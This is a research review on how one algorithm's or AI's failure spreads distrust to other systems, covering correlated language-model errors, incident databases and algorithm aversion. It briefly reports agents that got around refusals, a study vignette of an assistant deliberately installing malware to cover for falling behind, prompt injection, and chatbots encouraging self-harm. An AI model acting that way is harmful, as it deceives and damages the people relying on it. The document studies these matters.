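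Participants' knowledge of AI and algorithms, tested with a 16-question quiz, made no measurable difference to how much they generalised the failure. General technical training may therefore do little to prevent transference. The quiz did not test whether participants knew if the two agencies use the same supplier, which is the knowledge that would help an official most.

Transference also disappeared when a person made the final decision. In an experiment with 304 people, the average prediction of failure was 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone, 4.60 for a person, and 4.30 for an algorithm whose calculation informed a person's final decision. These ratings measure how much participants expected a human check to help, and they may have expected too much. Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when an employee took part. An agency could therefore reassure the public by promising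 a human check that achieves little, or by wrongly insisting that its software differs from the system that failed.

*Algorithmic Transference* claims in its subtitle that people overgeneralise, but its experiments only compare how far people generalise from an algorithm's failure and from a person's, without establishing how far they should. If Kentucky had bought the same software as Arkansas, the error in Arkansas would be strong evidence about Kentucky, and even 5.32 might be too low. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble each other because agencies hire different contractors or write their own. That is plausible for many systems, but the participants had no way to know it.

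None of the main experiments included a group that read about no failure, so part of the gap could reflect an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes than people. The note about different contractors is evidence against this, because a general distrust of algorithms should have persisted despite the note. The problem is more serious for three experiments in which Longoni and colleagues also asked whether people would apply for a benefit or service. Among 201 people who were expecting a child or had one under 18, reluctance to apply for family assistance averaged 3.97 out of 7 after an algorithm's failure and 2.93 after a person's. The expectation that the next algorithm would fail accounted for only 0.31 of that 1.04-point difference. Much of the rest may reflect a dislike of having an algorithm make decisions about one's family, which could exist without any scandal.

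### When an AI does something wrong on purpose

An algorithm that miscalculates has done its job badly, but the agents that got around refusals in 2026 did something many people would judge morally. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments on such judgements, with 720 and 684 people. Some participants read about an office assistant that deliberately put malicious software on company computers to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work and got many of them scolded. Others read about an assistant that installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. The assistant in each story was either an AI or a human.

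In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely either chatbot assistants or human assistants, as a group, were to act immorally. One assistant's sabotage damaged the reputation of the others whether it was a machine or a person. On a 7-point scale, the sabotage raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The increase was larger for chatbots, but chance could explain the difference.

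In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated how likely AIs in general and humans in general were to act immorally. An AI's sabotage raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while a human's sabotage barely changed the rating for humans, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard by which people judge AIs more harshly. The rating for AIs did rise more, but even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally.

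The difference may also be fair. Suppose a woman has known 900 people, 100 of whom behaved badly. One more bad acquaintance raises the share from 11.1% to 11.2%. Suppose she has also used nine AI systems, one of which behaved badly. If a tenth does too, the share rises from 11.1% to 20%. She applies the same rule to both groups, but her view of AIs changes far more because she has used so few. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may have too little experience with AIs to hold stable moral views of them, and also that AIs may simply seem alike.

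For the second experiment, the researchers gave the assistant a name, widened the groups and asked everyone about both humans and AIs, so they can't tell which change ended the spillover among humans. The wider group seems the most likely reason, since one dishonest secretary is better evidence about secretaries than about people in general. The researchers also excluded about 18% of their recruits for failing to identify whether the assistant was an AI or a human, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than most people who skim a news story.

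### One bad gauge among eight

People may react differently to failures they experience themselves. In a study by Richardson and colleagues, which Biswas and colleagues summarise, people used several algorithms for prediction tasks. After one algorithm performed poorly, they were less willing to use unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues traced this "one bad apple" effect to a drop in people's sense of what humans and AI can achieve together.

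Aviation researchers have studied this kind of spillover in more detail because a cockpit contains many automatic aids. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, distinguish component-specific trust, in which an operator judges each aid by its own reliability, from system-wide trust, in which she treats all the aids as one entity, so a single unreliable aid lowers her trust in the reliable ones.

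In a 2010 experiment by Keller and Rice, participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults, each with an automatic aid. An unreliable aid lowered their trust in the reliable one beside it. The unreliable aid made up half of that system, so participants had some reason to treat the whole system as unreliable. Later experiments therefore used four gauges and then eight, and the effect persisted.

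*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports an eight-gauge experiment in which one aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right. The unreliable aid's errors still reduced trust in the other seven. Its false alarms did more harm than its missed faults, both to how participants responded to the other aids' alarms and to how they behaved when those aids were silent. If the same holds in government offices, fraud detectors may be especially likely to lower trust in other systems, because most alarms from a detector for something rare are false.

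Those eight aids averaged 96% reliability. An operator who trusts every aid at that level will rely too much on the bad one and waste time checking seven that never need it. This is clearer evidence of a mistake than the Arkansas experiment, because the seven good aids had perfect records, whereas Longoni and colleagues' participants knew almost nothing about Kentucky's algorithm except that it was an algorithm.

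Rice and colleagues found a similar pattern in people who only imagined a failure. They asked 94 people to picture a flight and 120 others to picture a trip in a rental car. For about half of each group, the story included a failure: the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the fuel warning light came on when the tank was almost full. Compared with people whose story had no failure, these participants had less trust in both the failed device and the other devices they rated, including the plane's autopilot and landing gear and the car's brakes. The only predictor of lost trust in the other devices was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. Age, sex, income and familiarity with automation didn't predict it, but each failure group had only about 50 or 60 people, too few to rule out weaker influences. Participants also described their feelings after reading about a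 failure, which may have affected their answers.

Distrust can also spread from machines to people. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice told 392 people in the United States and India about failed oxygen masks. Trust fell in the aircraft's other devices and also in the pilots, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. This is hard to explain if people put machines in one group and humans in another, as Longoni and colleagues suppose. The participants seem to have grouped together everything that belonged to the airline. It is sensible to lose some trust in the maintenance manager, who may be responsible for the masks, but the flight attendants almost certainly aren't. A failed benefits program could similarly damage trust in the clerks who work with it.

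### Slow updating and overreaction

These results suggest that people overreact to failures, but Biswas and colleagues found the opposite when they tracked people's beliefs one answer at a time. Their simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about images. Participants estimated its chance of being right before each task and again after each of ten answers, once they had seen the correct answer. The researchers compared the changes in these estimates with those predicted by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

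The version they used treats a person's estimate, m, as though it rested on n earlier answers. The next answer should change the estimate by (x − m)/(n + 1), where x is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen ten answers. After one wrong answer, her estimate should fall by 7.3 points to 72.7%. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required, which would leave her at about 76%.

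The researchers had to infer n for each participant by asking what the participant would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. They excluded close to half the data under their strictest check on whether these replies made sense, but the rate of updating was still about half with looser checks.

Biswas and colleagues found that the AI's real accuracy on the previous task made no measurable difference once they accounted for the opinion participants carried over from it. People thus learned too slowly within a task and then took their imperfect conclusion into a new one.

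This can be consistent with Dietvorst and colleagues' results because a small change in belief can reverse a choice. Suppose a clerk thinks she is right 75% of the time and the software 78%. One error lowers her estimate of the software to 74%, which may be a smaller drop than the error warrants, and she stops using it. Anyone who sees only her choice will think she has overreacted. Dietvorst and colleagues gave people this sort of choice, with no way to rely on the model a little less.

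Dietvorst and colleagues compared lost confidence in an algorithm with lost confidence in a person, and Longoni and colleagues made a similar comparison of how far people generalise from a failure. People could react too little to an algorithm's mistakes and even less to a person's. In these comparisons they would appear biased against algorithms, although their larger error would be keeping too much confidence in people.

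Biswas and colleagues' participants saw every success and failure, whereas a newspaper reader hears about a scandal without learning how many cases the software got right. People who update cautiously in a laboratory could therefore still react sharply to a headline. The rate of one half is also an average over right and wrong answers, so participants may have responded more strongly to the wrong ones.

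Slow updating also makes a bad first impression last. Suppose a scandal elsewhere leads an official to think that her own software is right only 40% of the time, and she believes this as firmly as if she had seen ten cases. If the software then makes no errors, her estimate should reach 80% after 20 cases. If each success moves her only half as far as it should, she needs about 80 cases. A cautious office may not keep testing software it distrusts for that long.

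### Recovery after success

Trust can return much faster when people see a system succeed. Violette, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) by showing 326 people videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet two dollars of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss. The researchers converted each choice and the participant's confidence in it into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

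The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed immediately by a success. The score fell by 3.40 on average when the robot pushed the bottle instead of gripping it, and by 2.46 when it froze. It fell by only 0.67 when the robot threw away a stapler instead, and did not fall when it threw away a reusable thermos, which 42% of viewers considered a success. With about 30 people per group, the evidence that the type of failure mattered was weak after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

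If the pattern is right, people mind visible clumsiness more than a wrong action done smoothly. That would be a problem in a government office, where the most harmful errors may look like competent work. A well-written letter demanding payment of a debt that doesn't exist is more like the robot putting the thermos in the trash than the robot failing to grip the bottle.

All participants then watched two successful attempts, after which 95% bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Those whose first video had shown only a failure ended with an average score of 3.88, above where they had started but below the 4.58 of those whose first video had included a success. When the robot succeeded immediately after failing, the failure had no detectable effect on the next bet.

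This is encouraging, but the standard was low, because betting on the robot only requires believing that it will succeed more than half the time. Someone who starts with no idea how good the robot is, and then sees one failure and two successes, should put its chance of success at about 60%. That justifies a bet, but a confidence of nearly 4 out of 5 seems generous, and no welfare agency should accept software on that evidence.

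Violette and colleagues used the same robot throughout, so they did not test whether its successes would restore trust in other robots. The recovery in trust also depended on people seeing the robot try again. An agency that switches off its software after a scandal cannot observe new successes, and neither can a licensing office that switches off a different program in response. Distrust can then persist because nobody is collecting the information that might correct it.

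### From participants to institutions

A few researchers have run experiments on officials and military cadets, but the participants in the studies above were mostly members of the public. Many were recruited online for small payments, and Longoni and colleagues paid most of theirs 35 cents. Many participants responded within minutes to a short story about a system they would never use, so the experiments don't show whether the distrust would last until a department next bought software. None of the researchers measured an institution's decision.

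Unlike these participants, an official can ask the supplier whether her program shares code with the one that failed, check her own error records, or wait for the inquiry. Longoni and colleagues' results suggest that such information would help, because people stopped generalising once they believed the systems were different. But an official may also be blamed if her software fails after a public warning, whereas participants lost nothing by wrongly predicting failure in Kentucky.

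A modest average effect can still change many decisions if officials act only on strong suspicion. Suppose they would switch a system off only if they rated its chance of failure at 6 or 7 out of 7. If ratings in the Arkansas experiment followed a bell curve, about 45% of people who read about the algorithm's failure would have rated the next algorithm that high, compared with about 30% of those who read about a person's failure and rated the next person. The averages differ by only half a point, but about 1.5 times as many people would reach the threshold. If one of them wrote her first reaction into a rule for every algorithm in a ministry, the rule could stay in force long after she had changed her mind.

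## When a lesson from one system holds for another

How far people should generalise from one system's failure to another system depends on why the first failed and whether the second has the same weakness. If a welfare agency's fraud detector fails because of a faulty component, that is strong evidence about a licensing office's software that contains the same component. The failure is almost no evidence about the licensing software if the cause was specific to the welfare agency.

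Suppose 5% of government systems carry a certain fault, and an inquiry has just traced it to one component of the fraud detector. The head of the licensing office doesn't know whether her software contains that component, so she gives it a probability, s. If it does, her software has the fault too. If it doesn't, her software is like any other system and has a 5% chance of the fault. Altogether, the chance is

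s + (1 − s) × 0.05

At s = 0.9 this comes to 90.5%, and at s = 0.1 to 14.5%.

Some alarm is reasonable even at s = 0.1, because the chance has nearly tripled, from 5% to 14.5%. The general rate matters less than s. If only 1% of systems carried the fault, instead of 5%, the chance would still be 90.1% at s = 0.9 and 10.9% at s = 0.1. Most of the uncertainty is in s, which she can often find out. If she starts at s = 0.5, the chance is 52.5%, and it becomes either 5% or 100% once her supplier tells her honestly what is in the product.

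Often nobody knows the cause yet. Suppose that, based on early reports, there is a 60% chance that the fault lay in a language model that both systems use, and a 40% chance that it lay in the agency's own income records, which the licensing office never uses. Then s is 0.6 and the chance that her software has the fault is 62%. If the inquiry concludes that the fault lay in the records, the chance drops to 5%.

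A fault also does harm only in the cases that trigger it. An office whose clients all earned steady wages could have used Robodebt's income averaging for years without calculating a wrong debt.

### What two systems can share

A software component is only one of the things through which two systems can fail alike.

| Shared feature | How a failure could repeat | What the licensing office could check |
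|---|---|---|
| Model | Both products use one language model and inherit its weaknesses | Which model it is, and which version |
| Supplier | The same programmers and the same tests produced both | Known errors in the supplier's other products |
| Data | Both rely on records that someone else keeps for another purpose | What the records cover, and over what period |
| Task | Both look for something rare, so most alarms are false | How many of the software's flags prove right |
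| Legal setting | Neither gives notice or a usable appeal | What an applicant can do about a wrong flag |
| Staffing | Clerks have no time to question the output | How often clerks overrule it, and whether they are right |
| Exposure to attackers | Both read text from strangers, which may hide instructions | Who can put text in front of the software |

Comparing systems by supplier can hide lessons that carry over and suggest ones that don't. Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt were separate programs, yet both went wrong by averaging people's income. A comparison of suppliers alone would have missed this connection, which lay in the data and how both governments used it. Conversely, a department that buys network equipment from Fujitsu learns little about that equipment from Fujitsu's Horizon system, though it may learn something about how readily the company discloses faults.

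### Correlated errors in language models

Longoni and colleagues' argument that government algorithms have little in common works well for formulas written for a single benefits programme. It is weaker for products built on language models, because unrelated contractors may rent the same model from one of a few large developers. The American order to remove DeepSeek products accounted for this by including other firms' tools built on DeepSeek.

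Even models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among three wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

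Sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models matched by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm, after the researchers allowed for other factors. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. This is a problem for an office that wants to use the best model available and have a second, independent one check it.

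Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked as correct the mistakes it would have made too. The Patriot operators had a similar problem when two batteries reported the same false missile.

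These percentages cover only questions that both models failed, so they aren't values of s. The head of the licensing office wants to know how often her system fails when the other one does. Random picking is also a doubtful standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would choose the same wrong answer on more than a third of the questions they both missed.

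Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that the amount of unexplained agreement depends heavily on that standard. When they analysed answers from the same two leaderboards but allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer option, the unexplained agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

Two unrelated models can tend to fail on the same questions just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Each model is wrong 30% of the time overall. But when one is wrong, the other is wrong 43% of the time, because the question was probably hard.

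When two systems fail together because their task is hard, a researcher may not want to count this as a connection, but an official should, because the hard task is a common cause of both failures. The remedy depends on the cause. Changing supplier may help if the systems fail together because they use the same model, but if they fail because medical certificates are hard to judge, the new supplier's product will probably fail on the same certificates.

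Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real connection between models. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, the unexplained agreement almost vanished. A question that every model in the group gets wrong just looks hard. The agreement reappeared as they added models from other companies. They can't tell which explanation is right for Helm, and they prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. A supplier's claim that two of its models fail "independently" therefore means little unless the supplier says what it compared them with.

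### Whether variety is safer

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many organisations use the same algorithm to make the same kind of decision. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can leave everyone worse off, even if the shared algorithm is better than any alternative each organisation has, because they all make its mistakes together.

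Suppose twenty agencies each run a system with a 5% chance of a serious fault. On average one agency has the fault, whether or not they share a system. If the systems are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one is faulty and almost no chance that all are. If the agencies share one system, there is a 95% chance that none has the fault and a 5% chance that all do. A first failure is therefore less likely when agencies share a system, but it is much more informative because it shows that the other nineteen have the same fault, which a single repair fixes for all twenty.

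The people being judged may see this differently. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because the firms all used the same job description and an unqualified applicant should do badly at every firm.

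Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. They think other objections to monoculture have some force but don't settle the matter. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 result, so he knows the case against monoculture well.

Using a variety of models does not have to reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models can disagree about particular people. Such disagreement would help an agency that wants an independent second opinion, but it also means an applicant may be refused in one state and accepted in another because the states bought different products.

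Systems can also look alike without sharing a weakness. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), AI coding assistants seem to have made programmers' code more uniform in style while leaving their approaches to problems varied. Yet in the competitions it examines, the more uniform the entries were, the more their scores tended to fall when the organisers switched from public to hidden test data. Similar code may therefore be a reason to look for a shared fault, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

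### What incident databases can show

The 5% in the licensing example was made up, and no source gives the real figure. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect thousands of news reports of failures, but neither records how often the same systems were used without trouble.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a rising incident count can mean more reporting, more use or more harm per use. As a test case, they looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged these acts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD monitor had 8 and 77, but removing duplicates and articles that weren't about a particular person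 left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

The researchers then estimated the true totals from OpenAI's published figures and data on how many people use chatbots. Conversations with a harmful reply rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful reply fell from 60% to 33%. Someone reading only the databases would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous to use, when they had probably become safer.

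These totals are rough and may well be too high. They treat ChatGPT as typical of all chatbots, and OpenAI measured bad replies in conversations it described as challenging. Mengesha and colleagues give their own classification, in which use grows and harm per use falls, only a 59% chance of being right.

The databases are also a skewed sample. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that its method favours acute, alarming and legally visible events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. In government, a wrong demand for money can go unrecorded in the same way when somebody quietly pays it, as many subpostmasters did.

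Even the trend in the AI Incident Database is hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases. People report more incidents when AI is in the news, but journalists lose interest in each one as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the loss of interest probably has a much larger effect.

Common causes are also hard to find because researchers often don't record them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* assigns each incident one main failure, so its totals leave out contributing failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and what companies disclosed about such risks, links each incident to the company that provided the system and the one that used it. Its main analysis does not include the makers of components such as language models. Adding them did not change the study's results about disclosure, but the licensing office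 most needs to know who made the component.

Developers hold better records, but outsiders cannot analyse incident reports that companies keep to themselves, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes. The European Union's AI Act provides for serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish those reports. Even in aviation, which has international standards for investigating accidents, only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report, according to figures cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026).

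An incident database can still show that a kind of failure is possible, because that takes only one case. It can also lead an official to a detailed account of how the failure happened, which may be more useful to her than the number of incidents recorded.

### Learning from very few cases

Long before AI, organisations had to learn from events too rare for statistics. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies they use, which are to experience the event more richly and to simulate it.

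Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) applies the first strategy to airlines by treating a unique event as a detailed story instead of a single data point. Treated this way, the Medicare breach includes not only the intrusion but also the portal's inconsistent refusals, the warning sent to a public inbox and the weeks in which no official noticed. The licensing office can compare each of these with its own arrangements. It can also look for near misses, as the aviation and nuclear industries do, according to a chapter from National Academies Press.

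A more detailed account of a failure offers more causes to choose from, as the inquiry into the lost Tornado did. March and colleagues distinguish an organisation's need to agree on what happened from its need to be right about it, and they warn that the methods they observed guarantee neither. A minister who has promised a new rule within days is likely to settle for an explanation that people agree on, even if it might be wrong.

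Simulation can be cheaper and more direct. The head of the licensing office could obtain cases that the other agency's system mishandled, adapt them to her own forms and run them through her software. Suppose she thinks there is a 90.5% chance that her software has the same fault, that faulty software would mishandle 30% of such cases, and that sound software would handle them all correctly. Five correct answers in a row would lower the chance of a fault to about 62%, and twenty would lower it to under 1%. But the adapted cases have to represent the originals accurately, and an attacker wouldn't keep using the same ones.

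### Drawing lessons from success

Officials also copy what has worked elsewhere. In *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, Rose (1991) asks when and how far a programme that works in one place can transfer to another. In his account, officials who are dissatisfied with policy at home start by looking at programmes elsewhere and finish by working out what would happen if they adopted one. Where they look depends partly on which governments they feel close to. That feeling may be a poor guide for software, because a friendly government may keep its records quite differently.

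Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, question whether lesson-drawing is distinct from ordinary policy-making. They may be right, but Rose's last step is useful either way. For an automated system, that step means asking what made the system succeed and whether those conditions exist where it would be adopted.

When two systems are only partly alike, a failure in one is often better evidence about the other than a success would be. A single bad component can be enough to cause a failure, while a success usually needs several conditions at once. Suppose a system worked well in another ministry because of five conditions, such as clean records and clerks with time to check, and the licensing office has a 90% chance of meeting each one. If those chances are independent, the office has only a 59% chance of meeting all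 five.

This is only a tendency, because many failures also need a combination of conditions, as most of the benefits cases did. If the licensing office has a 90% chance of sharing the bad component and a 50% chance of lacking the safeguard, it has a 45% chance of repeating the whole failure.

A good record, like that of the chatbot XiaoIce, may also be partly due to luck or easy conditions. And officials often hear about successes from the supplier, who picks the best ones.

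### How long a lesson lasts

A lesson about a model can go out of date within months, because developers now replace models that quickly. Using OpenAI's figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable replies in roughly 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025. The share fell to about 20% after a new model arrived in August, and to about 8% from October, after an update. If an official had based a rule on the July figure, by October that figure would have been more than seven times too high. Later models also held up better in long conversations, where earlier ones had tended to get worse.

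This improvement was in one fault, and the company responsible for the fault measured it. Lawsuits over users' deaths had given chatbot companies strong reasons to improve, and much less effort would go into fixing a fault that caused a few licence applications to be misclassified. Few researchers seem to have tracked known faults across successive versions of a model, so it is hard to say how typical the improvement was.

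Some faults persist when one system replaces another. Prompt injection, for example, comes from how language models handle text, not from one version's training. A new product may also inherit the old one's errors. In Helm's test results, a Meta model that could read images gave the same wrong answer as a related text-only model on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Errors may also recur when the new model comes from another company, because the more accurate models in Kim and colleagues' data made more similar errors. A ministry that switches to a better model from another company will probably see fewer errors, but it may have seen some of the remaining ones before.

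If each update has a 30% chance of removing a particular fault, there is a 34% chance that the fault remains after three updates and a 12% chance after six. This applies only to an office that installs the updates. The Post Office still runs versions of Horizon decades after the first, and a contractor may keep an old model inside its product long after the developer has replaced it. The head of the licensing office therefore can't rely on the date of the other agency's failure and needs to ask what has changed in her own installation since then.

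Lessons about people and procedures tend to last longer, because replacing a model does not change how people act or what procedures they follow. For example, better software would not have made Michigan's claimants check their old online accounts.

Records of good performance go out of date too, because an update that removes one fault can introduce another. If the supplier replaced the model in March, the thousand correct decisions that the licensing office recorded in February are evidence about a product it no longer runs. They are still good evidence about the office's forms, its clerks and anything else the update didn't change.

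## Whether officials overcorrect, and what it costs

After the head of the licensing office estimates the chance that her software shares another agency's fault, she still has to decide what to do. If she switches the software off, clerks will decide the cases, and they make mistakes too. A restriction is an overcorrection if the total expected harm is greater with it than with the available alternative.

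### Comparing the machine with its replacement

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. Its software gets 4% of them wrong, and its staff would get 7% wrong without it. If the agency withdraws the software after a scandal, it will make 7,000 errors a year instead of 4,000, with no offsetting benefit if all errors are equally bad.

But machine errors and staff errors may not be equally harmful. Withdrawal is right if each machine error does more than 1.75 times as much harm as a staff error (7 ÷ 4 = 1.75), which isn't a high threshold. A clerk's typical mistake might be a late payment that she fixes after a phone call, while the software's might be a fraud finding that leads straight to a deduction from someone's wages. Michigan's decision to stop fully automatic fraud findings meets this test even if both kinds of error were equally harmful, because those findings were wrong about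 twice as often as findings in which an employee took part.

The agency can also pause the software while somebody checks it. Suppose there is a 14.5% chance that the software has a fault that raises its error rate from 4% to 20%, and that nobody would notice for a year. Giving all the work to staff for that year would add 3,000 errors if the software is sound and avoid 13,000 if it is faulty. On average, the switch would add about 680 errors, so it would be an overcorrection. Giving the work to staff for only one month, during a check, would add 250 errors if the software is sound. If the check finds a fault, staff can keep the work and the agency still avoids the 13,000 errors. On average, the pause would avoid about 1,670 errors, and it would be worthwhile even if the chance of a fault were only 2%.

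In August 2020, England had to choose between A-level grades adjusted by an algorithm and the grades teachers had proposed. The pandemic had stopped school exams, so the exams regulator used the algorithm to adjust teachers' grades, partly according to each school's past results. It lowered nearly 40% of them. After days of protest, the government let pupils have their teachers' grades instead. About 38% of entries received one of the top two grades, up from about 25% the year before. Pupils are very unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so many of the teachers' grades were probably too high.

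This was an overcorrection if the only aim was to keep results in line with earlier years, but whether the government was right depends mostly on how much worse it is to give a pupil too low a grade than too high a one. A pupil can lose a university place because of a grade that is too low, and the algorithm was especially hard on strong pupils at schools with weak records, who had no exam in which to prove it wrong. A grade that is too high usually does less harm to the pupil, though it can leave a university with more students than places.

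Officials also have a personal reason to withdraw a machine too readily. The 3,000 extra errors would be spread among many clerks and probably wouldn't make the news, but one more machine error after a public warning could end an official's career. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research that found people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. Leaving a machine switched off may feel like inaction.

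### The argument that people are biased against machines

In *Robophobia*, law professor Woods (2022) argues that law and policy constantly make the mistake of judging an algorithm by whether it has any flaws, when the crucial question is whether it outperforms the current way of doing the job. He notes that patients prefer a human diagnosis even when told that the computer is more effective, and that lawyers hesitate to rely on computer searches for evidence, even though these have proved more accurate than human searches.

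Woods's best evidence dates from 1954, when Paul Meehl argued that statistical tables could predict patients' behaviour better than doctors relying on training and intuition. Later reviews that pooled many studies supported his claim in a range of fields. Yet doctors still put their own intuitions first, Woods writes. Legal scholars have mostly worried about bias in the algorithms themselves. When Woods searched law journals for articles on algorithmic bias, he got more than 500 results, only one of which discussed human bias against algorithms.

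Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) point out in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that writers use "algorithm aversion" for preferring a human when the algorithm is better, when nobody knows which is better, and even when the human is better. The preference looks like a clear mistake only when the algorithm is better, and even then there may be a good reason to want a human in a particular case. Many government offices don't know which is better. For example, a ministry that has never measured its clerks' error rate can't say whether its software makes fewer errors.

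Some of the causes of algorithm aversion that Sunstein and Gaffe list are errors, such as ignorance of why algorithms perform well. Others are closer to values, such as a wish to keep control or a moral objection to being judged by a machine. A mother might accept a slightly higher chance of error to have a person decide whether she keeps her children, and that preference is not a mistake, even if an official overrules it for the sake of accuracy. Sunstein and Gaffe also include "asymmetrical forgiveness", a stronger reaction to an algorithm's error than to a person's, which is the cause most likely to produce overcorrection after a scandal.

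One reply to Woods is that research on Meehl's question supports using formulas that have been tested against people, and the product a ministry has just bought may not have been. Michigan would have needed to test MiDAS against its staff to learn how they compared.

The law can also favour machines, as the English presumption about computer evidence does. Woods accepts that people sometimes rely too much on machines, including ones they distrusted at first. He counts this among the reasons to be wary, along with concerns about equality and the political economy of who makes and uses the technology. But he adds that people have a terrible record of bias, so an unfair algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces.

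Governments' reactions can be narrower than Woods suggests. He writes that it would be a mistake to reject self-driving cars because of a single fatal accident, yet "all too often this is what we do". After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests but let other companies continue theirs. Waymo, a rival, opened a paid service near Phoenix that December.

### Soldiers, cadets and civil servants

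Most experiments on algorithm aversion use members of the public, but a few have used people who might face such decisions at work. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a close copy of a real AI system that recommends targets. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest for strikes likely to cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

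This was aversion in the strict sense only if the AI was at least as accurate as the officers. Extra doubt about a strike that could kill many civilians also isn't obviously harmful. More detail closed the gap, which suggests that some of the doubt came from missing information that a better display could supply. But detail can make wrong recommendations more convincing as well as right ones, so a higher approval rate alone doesn't mean better decisions.

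News reports from Gaza describe almost the opposite behaviour. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that a system called Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets and was only 90% accurate. They said they spent seconds checking each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 90% applied to the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Fortune (2024), which summarised these accounts, could not verify them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the claim about seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. In that case, the army's rules determined how far the system was trusted, and an experiment on individual soldiers would not measure it.

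Soldiers can also doubt each recommendation and still depend heavily on the system. Shereshevsky gives an example in which a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80% of the human recommendations but only 40% of the AI's, they would approve 80 strikes a year from the human-led process and 7,300 from the AI system.

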